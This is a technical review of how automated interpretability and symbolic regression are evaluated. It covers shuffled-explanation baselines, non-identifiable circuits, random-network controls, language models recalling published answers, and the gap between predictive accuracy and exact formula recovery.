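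If a scorer relied only on the position of the marks, every explanation of a feature would get the same score, as in Schmidt and Lipson's published formula, and choosing the best-scoring explanation would be the same as picking one at random. A scorer that does follow the explanation could still be misled by one such as "the token in the middle of the passage", which would direct it to the shortcut and could score well for thousands of unrelated features. Chen does not report any such explanation, but a long search that rewards high scores could find one.

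### Testing with the wrong explanation

One way to check whether a score depends on the explanation is to swap in a different feature's explanation, called a shuffled explanation. If the score hardly changes, it comes from something else, such as the position of the marks. Chen recommends also reporting the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation, and treating an explanation's score as evidence only if it beats that rule's score and shuffling removes the advantage.

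For a fairer test, Chen built new 64-token passages from ordinary web text. In passages where a feature was active, its strongest activation was at a random position. Guessing the same position for every feature now gave a correlation of only 0.015, even with the best choice of position.

| Scorer | Real explanation | Shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |

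These are averages over 49 features. Jev did better with the real explanation for 46 of them, and about 0.285 of its score came from picking out tokens within passages. Both models must therefore have used the explanations.

The test covers only one sparse autoencoder, and Jev's developer has not disclosed how the model works or what data it was trained on. On OpenAI's neurons, two open models of the same type as Jev did no better with real explanations than with shuffled ones. Llama did clearly better with real explanations, but not clearly better than a rule that was given the best position for each feature. Finding that position requires knowing the true activations.

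Preparing new passages can also introduce errors. GPT-2 produces unusually large internal values at the first position of any text, and the autoencoder's training data had a special start marker there. When Chen left the marker out, the first real token received a median of 84% of the autoencoder's total activation, and the results barely matched Neuronpedia's. A researcher who missed this would have scored explanations against activations that mostly reflected a token's position.

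The fuzzing items need a different fix. If marks had the same distribution in inactive passages as in active ones, any rule based only on marks would have an expected balanced accuracy of 0.5. Chen suggests giving each inactive passage the marks of a randomly chosen active passage of the same length, but did not build or test such items.

An explanation can pass the shuffled test and still be inaccurate. The label "the word stop" would easily beat the explanation of an unrelated feature, even though it omits that "don't" or "won't" must come before "stop". The test also doesn't show what the network does with the feature. Chen cites Huang and colleagues, who found that an explanation can have a high simulation score and still miss a neuron's causal role. A label may correctly predict every token on which a neuron is active, even though changing the neuron's activation has no effect on how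 the network handles the concept in the label.

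## How many different explanations fit the same network?

Even when a score depends on an explanation's content, several explanations may share the top score. Statisticians call a model identifiable if different parameter values always produce different data distributions, so that enough data would reveal the right values. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) extended the term to explanations of neural networks. An explanation is identifiable if, given the available evidence, no incompatible explanation meets the same criteria.

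Formulas can fail this requirement in practice even when data are plentiful. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of x² and x² + log x, which are indistinguishable at large x when the data are slightly noisy. At x = 100, the formulas give 10,000 and 10,004.6. If each measurement has an error of about 1%, or 100, it takes about 1,900 measurements at that point for the difference to reach twice the standard error. Even then, x² + 5 would fit almost as well as x² + log x, because log x rises only from 4.6 to 5.3 between x = 100 and x = 200. At x = 0.1, though, the first two formulas give 0.01 and −2.29, so one measurement there would be enough to distinguish them.

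### Two pathways that do the same job

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a very small network with the same problem. Its input X is either 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output therefore always equals X, and either component alone would be enough to produce it.

Suppose a researcher tests each circuit by setting everything outside it to 0. Circuit A alone reproduces the network's output for both inputs, and so does circuit B, so each is sufficient. But removing either one from the full network doesn't change the output, so neither is necessary. A preference for small circuits doesn't help the researcher choose between them, since A and B are the same size and play identical roles.

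Activation patching can settle the question. If the researcher copies A's value from a run with X = 1 into a run with X = 0, the network outputs 1. A circuit that contains only B predicts 0, because it leaves A out.

| Circuit | Correct on normal inputs | Correct when X = 0 and A is set to 1 | Correct when X = 0 and B is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |

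In this example, the researcher knows which components to patch. In a large network, a backup pathway may work only on certain inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will expose it. Language models have such backups. When one component is ablated, others sometimes compensate, which researchers call the "hydra effect".

The example also shows that common expectations of a circuit can conflict. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three of them into statistical tests. A circuit should perform its task as well as the whole network, removing it should leave the network unable to do the task, and it should have no unnecessary connections. With duplicate pathways, no circuit meets all three. Removing only A or only B leaves the network able to do the task, and a circuit with both includes a pathway it doesn't need.

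Shi and colleagues applied their tests to six published circuits. The two that researchers had built into a network by hand passed, but the four discovered in trained language models only partly met the criteria. The best of these four, a circuit for continuing repeated text, passed two of the three tests. Removing 20% of the connections in two circuits had little effect on how well they matched the model. Still, the discovered circuits were far from random subsets of the network. Each test evaluates one circuit at a time, so the results don't show how many other circuits would do equally well.

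### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues counted explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

They first tried every possible circuit and kept those that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. For each circuit, they looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the neurons' activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, about 45,500 in all. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps under intervention. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

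A second network of the same size shows why there are so many interpretations. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 for one of its circuits. One neuron's activation falls as more of the inputs are 1, so it has three levels. If the cut-off between off and on is between the lower two levels, the neuron is a NAND gate, which is off only when both inputs are 1. If the cut-off is between the upper two, it is a NOR gate, which is on only when both inputs are 0. Either reading can be part of a consistent account of XOR.

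Another neuron in this circuit takes input from a NAND gate and a NOR gate. The NOR gate can never be on while the NAND gate is off, because both of the gates' inputs would have to be 0 and 1 at once. Normal runs therefore never show how the neuron responds to that combination, and "OR" and "copy the NAND gate" fit equally well. Forcing the gates into that state could help decide between these two explanations. The NAND and NOR readings, by contrast, arise because the method uses only two values to describe a neuron with three levels. The huge counts thus depend partly on the vocabulary the search allows.

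The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches in the algorithm-first search rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. These counts are underestimates, because the search covered only circuits that left out at least 30% of the network.

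Training a network to compute more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Large language models perform far more tasks than these networks, so they may have fewer alternative explanations, but nobody can search them exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues also studied a somewhat larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' behaviour.

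### Matching any algorithm to any network

The algorithm-first search is part of causal abstraction, an approach in which an algorithm explains a network if interventions on both have matching effects. A network may spread one of the algorithm's variables over many neurons, so researchers often transform the activations into new coordinates first. They then use activation patching to swap only the coordinates that are supposed to hold the variable, and reverse the transformation before the network continues its run. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap. Most studies allow only linear transformations, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity.

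Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, every algorithm for a task perfectly matches every network that performs it, under four further conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Some setting of each layer's activations can produce each possible output.
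- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

This is because activations that differ for every input identify the input that produced them. The transformation can therefore act as a lookup table that identifies the inputs in a swap and picks activations that lead to the required output. Like Schmidt and Lipson's published score, a test that every candidate can pass perfectly cannot be used to choose among them.

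Sutter and colleagues also showed that a computer can find such transformations in practice. They tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, whom the model has to name as "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With flexible transformations, interchange intervention accuracy was 100% even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The proof does not cover these models, because it assumes the network solves the task. In a smaller test with random networks that compared pairs of vectors, accuracy exceeded 80%.

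Linear transformations, by contrast, came close to a perfect match on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model only once it was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's performance during training. This makes them more informative, but only if the network stores the variable linearly, an assumption the test cannot justify. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a transformation should be.

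They describe the perfect match in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. In the experiments, the flexible transformations worked on held-out sentences but failed when the test sentences contained only names that had not appeared in training. This kind of overfitting can therefore go undetected when the held-out data closely resemble the training data.

### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" to mean finding an explanation in a network that has learned nothing. The term comes from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal appeared related to the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, which is the same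 error as trusting the best of many worthless explanations.

The paper reproduces this result with BERT, a language model, after giving it random weights. The test used 300 sentences from film reviews and measured whether various components of BERT's activations, averaged over each sentence, correlated with positive or negative sentiment. Some correlations were nominally significant, with a p-value below 0.05, a threshold that about five of every 100 independent tests would pass by chance. According to the paper, the correlations would probably not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0005 for 100 tests.

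This correction would not fix the problem with a larger experiment, which used probes, simple classifiers trained on 1,000 sentences to predict sentiment from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network's activations still depend on the words in a sentence, and words like "awful" are good clues to sentiment. So the probes' success doesn't show that training taught the network to recognise sentiment.

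The comparison with random networks gives a p-value of

(1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

If seven of 100 random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is 8/101, or about 0.08. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05 if none scores as high as the trained one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure:

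| Failure | What goes wrong | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance, such as the choice of examples or the number of tests | More data, repeated runs, corrections for multiple comparisons |
| Misspecification | No explanation of the permitted kind fits well | Permitting other kinds of explanation |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Fewer permitted explanations, or more informative interventions |
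| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The measurement is sound but does not support the claim | Comparison with random networks |

A multiple-comparison correction addresses only part of estimation error. It gives no basis for choosing between A and B in the network with duplicate pathways, because both fit perfectly and neither fit is due to chance.

The paper divides non-identifiability into underspecification and overdetermination. In underspecification, many predictive explanations fit the same data, such as x² and x² + log x. This mainly affects methods that only observe a network, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, and restricting the permitted explanations can reduce it. In overdetermination, the network itself contains several pathways that can each produce the behaviour. This mainly affects methods that intervene on the network, such as circuit discovery. Restricting the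 candidates to a single pathway would hide the fact that the network has several.

### Random networks have real structure

Automated interpretability also produces plausible explanations for random networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three random versions. One had the weights from before training. The other two had weights redrawn at random with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. One of these kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens, and the other redrew them too. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote and scored explanations for 100 features from each autoencoder.

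Trained and random models often had similar fuzzing scores, especially when the models were larger. A control, which used the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, did much worse and scored close to chance in the largest model. This suggests that random models score well because they still start from the same vector each time a word appears, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for that word and the explainer can name it. One such feature was active on the word "papers", whether it referred to academic, legal or abrasive papers.

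An explanation such as "the word 'papers'" is therefore true of the random network, but its high score is not evidence of something the network learned. Heap and colleagues accept that autoencoders may faithfully describe the simple computation a random network performs.

They also found a difference that the average scores don't show. For each feature, they calculated the entropy of its activation over tokens, which is 0 if the feature is active on only one token and 3 bits if its activation is spread evenly over eight. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, while in random models it tended to stay low. Some features of the trained models were active on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations, whereas in random models, features active on more tokens generally had worse explanations.

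Random layers can also preserve structure already in their input. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where D contains the directions of many features and z lists their strengths, most of which are 0. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but z is still mostly zeros, so an autoencoder can look for the same features. In tests on artificial data, random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues did not determine which effect matters more in language models.

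This makes a random network a demanding comparison, and the result depends on which parts are randomised. In another experiment from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The trained embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the embeddings passed through random layers. The final trained layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training the layers had added something, although much of the geographical information was already in the embeddings. Randomising the embeddings as well would have tested the effect of training the whole network, not just the layers.

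In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but restricted parts of the autoencoder to random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary autoencoders. However, the restricted versions were not entirely random. In one, each feature's direction could move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stayed at least 0.8. A direction at that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature perpendicular to the starting direction, which leaves considerable room for learning.

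Their test on artificial data, where they knew the true features, gives more direct evidence that very different sets of features can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. They mixed 3,200 features, some much more common than others, into activations with 100 dimensions. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common, while the fourth recovered 43%.

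### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Several explanations can be true together if they describe a network at different levels of detail. "The network computes XOR" is compatible with "the network checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1". Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by counting explanations as incompatible only if they had the same purpose and the same way of simplifying the network, but gave different algorithms or locations. But a more detailed description could reconcile some of the explanations they counted. For example, the neuron that can be interpreted as either a NAND or a NOR gate has three levels of activation, and describing all three removes the need to classify it as one or the other.

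Another, more pragmatic reply is that an explanation only needs to predict what a network does and guide interventions on it, so thousands of circuits for XOR are harmless if they all do both. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

Whether an explanation works depends on what someone wants to do with it. In the network with duplicate pathways, a circuit containing only A is enough to predict the output on normal inputs. But an engineer who relies on that circuit to disable the behaviour will remove A and find that the behaviour continues, because B still produces it. So even a pragmatist has reason to find out about B if they want to control the network.

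*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a pragmatic position but asks researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer and which kinds of explanation they considered. Once these choices are fixed, how well each candidate fits is objective. If several fit equally well, researchers should report all of them. For the duplicate pathways, a researcher who has tested only normal inputs should report that either pathway is sufficient, and one who has also patched A and B can report that the network uses both.

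## Does a language model find the explanation or recall it?

Genetic programming assembles formulas without regard to their meaning, so most of its candidates make no scientific sense. If the highest-scoring one resembles known physics, that is some evidence that it is right. If 90% of true formulas look sensible to an expert, compared with 1% of the false ones in a random search, looking sensible multiplies the odds that a formula is true by 90. A language model proposes what people would be likely to write, so nearly all its candidates look sensible, including the false ones. If 99% of its true formulas and 95% of its false ones look sensible, looking sensible multiplies the odds by only 1.04, and an expert who approves a formula because it sounds right adds almost no evidence beyond its score.

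The answer may also have been in a language model's training data. If the model is recalling an explanation, the explanation can be correct without showing that the system could explain something new. Symbolic regression researchers met this problem first, because many of their test problems came from textbooks.

### Equations that are hard to recite

A standard test for symbolic regression uses 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-SRBench* that language models can often recite these equations from the variable names and the problem description. When the small model Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly proposed formulas for these problems, its error dropped suddenly within the first few iterations. A search that learns from the data should improve more gradually.

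Shojaee and colleagues built 239 new problems of two kinds. The 111 LSR-Transform problems are Feynman equations rearranged so that an input becomes the output. For example, the law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², could become r = √(Gm₁m₂/F). The rearranged equations are no longer than the originals, and GPT-4o wrote a new description for each. The team dropped any problem that a language model could solve without data.

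The 128 LSR-Synth problems combine familiar terms with invented ones. In chemistry, the rate of a reaction might include the standard term −kA, where A is a concentration, and an invented term such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴). GPT-4o suggested the terms and judged whether each combination was new. The team then checked that the equations could be solved numerically, and two experts reviewed their plausibility.

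Shojaee and colleagues measured how much recall remained by prompting three models for formulas without giving them any data. The best of these, GPT-4o-mini, gave the right form for 7% of the LSR-Transform problems. On LSR-Synth, it did so for 4.5% of the physics problems and none of the others. A form counted as right if GPT-4o judged it equivalent to the true equation, ignoring the constants. These judgements matched human ones on 94.6% of a sample of 130 problems.

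With data, the best system, LLM-SR, found the right form for 31.5% of LSR-Transform problems. In LLM-SR, a language model writes formulas as short programs and an evolutionary search improves them. On LSR-Synth, the best system reached about 13.5% over all four fields, weighted by the number of problems. The paper gives 28.1% as the best result, but that figure covers only the 25 materials science problems.

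Systems also did worse on LSR-Transform than on Feynman equations of the same length. This would be expected if they had been recalling the original equations, but rearranged equations may also be harder to find for other reasons, such as extra square roots.

### New equations made from familiar parts

Scores on LSR-Synth have since risen sharply. Later papers count a problem as solved if at least 95% of a formula's test predictions are within 1% of the true values. With Llama 3.1 8B, LLM-SR solves an average of 24% of problems across the four fields. With the same model, *A-SR* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) averages 48% and *L2G-SR* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averages 86%. *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) raised another model's score from 5% to 65% by changing only its instructions and the order of the steps in the search. The language model stayed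 the same in each comparison, so greater scientific knowledge cannot explain these gains.

LSR-Transform scores have risen much less. The same three systems that used Llama 3.1 8B solved 34%, 41% and 44% of the LSR-Transform problems. *AutoSR* (2026) reports algebraically equivalent formulas for all six of the problems it selected, but six is too few to estimate a success rate for the whole set.

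Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, asked whether the problems require a language model's knowledge. They wrote a simple program with a fixed library of powers, sines, cosines, exponentials, logarithms, square roots and some products of variables. The library has 60 terms for a problem with three variables. The program starts with the variables themselves, adds whichever term reduces the error most, refits all the constants, and repeats this up to five times. It has no information about what the variables mean.

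They then ran the same search with terms proposed by a language model, and again with both sets combined. The table gives averages over four runs on 129 problems, one more than in the original paper.

| Source of terms | Predictions within 1% | Right form |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed library | 77.7% | 19.8% |
| Language model, given variable names and context | 49.8% | 8.1% |
| Language model, given anonymous variables | 41.1% | 2.7% |
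| Fixed library and language model with context | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Powers and products only | 27.5% | 1.6% |
| Powers and products, and language model with context | 58.1% | 10.1% |

The fixed library did better than the language model, and adding the model's terms to it made almost no difference. Over the four runs, the model with context met the 1% standard 257 times, and the library also met it in 254 of those cases. The model helped a lot only when Yao and colleagues removed most of the library. The scientific context helped the model, but mostly to suggest terms that the full library already had.

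This happens because an invented term can be new to chemistry and still consist of ordinary mathematical parts. LSR-Synth prevents a model from recalling a whole equation, so a high score shows that a system can fit unfamiliar combinations of familiar terms, but not that it needed scientific knowledge to do so.

Yao and colleagues limit their conclusion to this benchmark, these libraries and this amount of search. They also removed only the operators that each true equation needed, which should hurt more than removing irrelevant ones. It did hurt more, but with 15 problems the difference could be due to chance.

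A test of automated interpretability could similarly include a fixed list of stock labels, such as "legal text" or "words about time", and check how often the best of them scores as well as the explainer's label. If it often did, the test would be a poor measure of the explainer's ability to come up with explanations.

### Testing recall before the search

Another approach is to measure what a model can recite and then compare its results on familiar and unfamiliar problems. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, did this for 14 models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, on 118 problems from current research. Before giving a model any data, they described only the variables and asked it five times for the published formula. They counted a formula as recalled if at least three answers had the right structure. All 14 models recalled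 the same 11 formulas, and no model recalled any of another 46. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most, at 44%.

The models then had to find a version of each published formula with new terms added, by choosing inputs for a simulator and studying its outputs. They recovered at least the published part in 92% of attempts on the formulas that every model had recalled, compared with 61% on those that none had. But they recovered the complete new formula only 12% to 13% of the time, whether or not the original was familiar. On the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a substance absorbs light, all 14 models found the published part but none found the complete formula.

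Models can still find laws they cannot recall. GPT-6 recovered 42% of the complete formulas overall, and 39% of those that no model had recalled.

In a separate test on real data, the models beat the best published formula on 12% of the problems where every model had recalled it and 36% of those where none had. Recalling a formula may make a model less likely to search for a better one, but the best-known formulas may also be the hardest to improve.

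### An agent that could recite the circuit

Haklay and colleagues examined the same problem in interpretability. They tested whether their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, could reproduce published findings about six circuits.

| Task | Network | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient of a gift | GPT-2 small | 18 attention heads | 6 |
| Name the recipient of a gift | Pythia-160M | 14 attention heads | 7 |
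| Complete a year so that it is later than another | GPT-2 small | 8 attention heads, 4 other layers | 2 |
| Complete a three-letter acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 attention heads | 3 |
| Name the colour of an object | GPT-2 medium | 27 attention heads | 3 |
| Name the object in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 attention heads | 4 |

The agent received the list of components and 20 example prompts, and had to describe what each component does. It could use activation patching, look up which tokens a head attends to, and see which words a component's output makes more likely. Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions, and GPT-5 matched the descriptions to the published ones. Over three analyses of each circuit, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component.

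For comparison, Claude also wrote descriptions in a single pass, from a fixed set of results produced with the same tools. Both systems' descriptions came fairly close to the published explanations, and the agent did no better overall than the single pass. The agent designed sensible experiments, such as replacing the people in a prompt with companies to see whether a head responds only to human names. But the evaluation only compared final descriptions with published ones, so careful testing didn't itself count toward the score.

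Both systems could also draw on what Claude had read. The first task in the table, indirect object identification, uses prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the network should complete with "Mary". Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the circuit for this task, without running any experiments. The answer they print gives the layer, number and published role of 16 of the 18 heads. GPT-5, the judge, could also recite parts of the circuit.

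Claude could recite most of the right answers when asked directly, but a researcher who had not tested for recall could easily have missed this. In its ordinary work as the agent, Claude did not mention that it recognised the task. Most of its descriptions did not use the original paper's terms, and its descriptions also contained mistakes.

Claude could also guess well without recalling anything specific. For the task with boxes, it repeatedly said that it did not recognise the circuit, but it still suggested that the network would link each object to its box, look back for the box named in the question and copy the object's name. This broadly matches the published account. Any network that solves this task must do something similar, so a plausible description needs little evidence from the network itself.

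### Scrambling the evidence

To find out whether the systems used their experimental results, Haklay and colleagues gradually scrambled the tools' outputs on the gift task in GPT-2 small. Each output became

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

where α runs from 0 (no scrambling) to 1 (only the shuffled result). A system that relied on memory alone would do equally well at every α.

Both systems did almost as well as before at values of α up to about 0.7. They may have relied on memory, or they may have found the real pattern despite the noise. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the recipient's name and 0.02 to each of ten other tokens, and shuffling moves the 0.8 to one of the others. At α = 0.6, that token gets 0.49 and the recipient's name gets 0.33. The recipient's name no longer has the highest value, but if the shuffling differs between prompts, the highest value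 falls on a different token each time, while the recipient's name always gets about 0.33. A careful reader could still work out what the head does by comparing several results.

Both systems did much worse above 0.7. Scrambling the tools' outputs does not affect what Claude has read, so memory alone cannot explain the drop, and the systems must have used the evidence. But they may have used it to check a remembered answer, which is easier than finding one. A test could separate the two by giving the agent one head's number and another head's results. Its description would fit the first head if it came from memory and the second if it came from the evidence.

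### When the published answer is doubtful

Comparing an agent with published work also assumes that the published work is right. Researchers had labelled attention head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that rejected the published label would lose marks, even though it might be right.

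The circuit for the task with boxes raises similar doubts. Its largest group has 40 heads, which are supposed to attend to the correct object and copy its name. Across 500 examples, 28 of these heads gave the correct object the most attention less than half the time, and one did so only 2% of the time. These heads may still contribute to the task, but the group's description fits some of them poorly.

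Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that does not need published answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the network's next-token predictions. Each head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it attends to and another that determines what information it passes on. Haklay and colleagues swapped each set separately, measured how much the predictions changed, and averaged the two results to get a distance between the heads.

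A good grouping places each head close to the others in its group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this as

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is a head's average distance from the others in its group and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the score is 0.33. The highest possible score is 1, and a negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table shows the average scores for five of the circuits.

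| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Gift, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups scored well above random ones on every circuit, so they reflect something about how these networks work. Both automated systems beat random groups too, but their average scores were close to zero or below it. On four of the five circuits, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the published ones, but on the Pythia circuit there was almost no relationship between score and agreement.

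With this measure, a recited grouping scores well only if the heads in each group are similar in the network. But it tests only the grouping, so swapping the descriptions of two groups would make both wrong without changing the score. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept.

### The value of prior knowledge

Scientists also rely on what they have read, and a search that ignores existing knowledge wastes most of its effort. Suppose each proposal from a language model has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and each random formula has a 1 in a million chance. A search then needs 29 proposals from the model, or about three million random formulas, to have a 95% chance of including the right answer. Good prior knowledge therefore makes the right answer easier to find and leaves fewer false candidates that could be selected by luck. It does not help if the model would never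 propose the right answer.

*Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Saveliev, Holt and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose terms for a formula and uses data to select among them. The program fits a formula built from these terms, measures how much the error on validation data would rise without each one, and keeps the six whose removal would raise it most. On genetic data, it suggested a new relationship between DNA methylation, a chemical modification of DNA, and the pausing of the enzyme that copies genes into RNA. A laboratory experiment later supported the hypothesis. The language model's training data may have helped it propose the relationship, but it could not have recalled the experiment's result, because the experiment had not yet been done.

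Saveliev and colleagues also describe a variant in which a second language model decides which terms to keep, partly by how plausible they seem. This risks counting the same prior knowledge twice, because plausibility has already influenced which terms the first model proposed. An interpretability agent can avoid this by treating anything it recalls as a hypothesis. For example, Claude's recited list of heads would be a good starting point for a study of GPT-2 small, as long as the agent tests the listed roles with experiments on the network.

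## Does accurate prediction show that the right formula was found?

A formula can be tested on new points from the same range as the data used to find it, or on points outside that range, which are harder to predict. Exact recovery is a stricter standard that requires the formula to be algebraically equivalent to the one that generated the data. Researchers usually test only predictions within the original range, because they can do so by setting aside part of the data, but a scientist looking for a law wants exact recovery.

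Kahlmeyer and colleagues illustrate the difference with Newton's law of cooling. The temperature of an object after t minutes is

T(t) = R + (S − R)e^(−kt)

where R is the temperature of the room, S is the object's starting temperature, and k sets the speed of cooling. They fitted a polynomial to the first 35 minutes. It was accurate over that period, but for later times it predicted temperatures below that of the room. A formula from PySR, a widely used genetic programming system, held up better.

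Suppose coffee starts at 90°C in a room at 20°C and follows Newton's law of cooling, with k = 0.05 per minute. A cubic polynomial through the temperatures at 0, 10, 20 and 30 minutes stays within 0.2°C of the law for the whole half hour. After an hour, the law gives 23.5°C and the polynomial gives 2°C.

More testing within the range cannot rule out such errors. Gao, Yi and Sun (2026) point out in *MorphingNet* that one can always add a term that is tiny inside the range and huge outside it. For example, adding 0.001x¹⁰ changes a formula's value by at most 0.001 between −1 and 1, but by about 59 at x = 3.

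Strict exact recovery guarantees correct predictions everywhere, but benchmarks often use a looser definition. Kahlmeyer and colleagues count a formula as recovered if it differs from the true one only by a constant offset or a constant factor. Under this rule, a cooling formula that is always five degrees too high counts as recovered.

### Recovering hidden formulas

Kahlmeyer and colleagues released the benchmark ERBench in June 2026. Its test set has 1,000 secret formulas, and a program receives only data generated from them. The researchers ran five symbolic regression systems and ordinary linear regression on the benchmark.

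| System | Method | Formulas recovered | Shared sub-expressions | Edits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | Genetic programming | 29% | 0.49 | 13.4 |
| gplearn | Genetic programming | 5% | 0.27 | 45.2 |
| DSR | Neural network that learns by trial and error on each dataset | 0% | 0.28 | 17.6 |
| E2E | Neural network trained in advance on many formulas | 0% | 0.17 | 30.4 |
| Operon | Genetic programming | 0% | 0.13 | 37.0 |
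| Linear regression | Weighted sum of the variables | 0% | 0.25 | 14.6 |

The fourth column is the intersection over union of the two formulas' sub-expressions. If the true formula is (x + y) × z and the answer is (x + y) + z, they share x, y, z and x + y. The two full formulas also count as sub-expressions, which makes six in total, so the score is 4/6, or 0.67. The last column is the average number of node insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn the answer's expression tree into the true one.

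On shared sub-expressions, linear regression scored almost as well as DSR, the second-best system. Its formulas also needed fewer edits than those of any other system except PySR. Linear regression was bound to get the form wrong, but its formulas were short and so added few wrong parts. The other systems often produced large trees with many incorrect sub-expressions.

Kahlmeyer and colleagues conclude from PySR's average score of 0.49 that even its wrong answers contain about half the right parts. But that average includes the formulas it recovered. If each recovered formula scored 1, the wrong answers averaged only (0.49 − 0.29) / 0.71, or about 0.28, the same as DSR.

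All the systems ran with their developers' default settings. The results therefore show what a new user would get, which may be well below what an expert could achieve.

Kahlmeyer and colleagues found that PySR recovered nearly all the public Feynman equations with one to three operators and almost none with more than 13. Recovery fell steadily as they added noise and rose with more data. Three systems trained in advance could recover x² from points in the range used for their training, but their success rate dropped sharply when the points came from a shifted range.

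### Near-perfect fits on SRBench

Scores look much better on SRBench, the field's standard benchmark since 2021. It includes 130 known formulas, 116 from Feynman's lectures and 14 from a textbook on dynamical systems. Researchers often report the share of these problems on which a program's R² on test data exceeds 0.999. Gao and colleagues' system, a network in which every unit is a formula, reached this standard on 97% of the problems when the data had no noise and 70% at the highest noise level. The best earlier results they list are 88% and 68%. *Towards symbolic regression for interpretable clinical decision scores* (2025) reports 84% without noise for the program Brush, but notes that Brush's design may prevent it from recovering exact equations.

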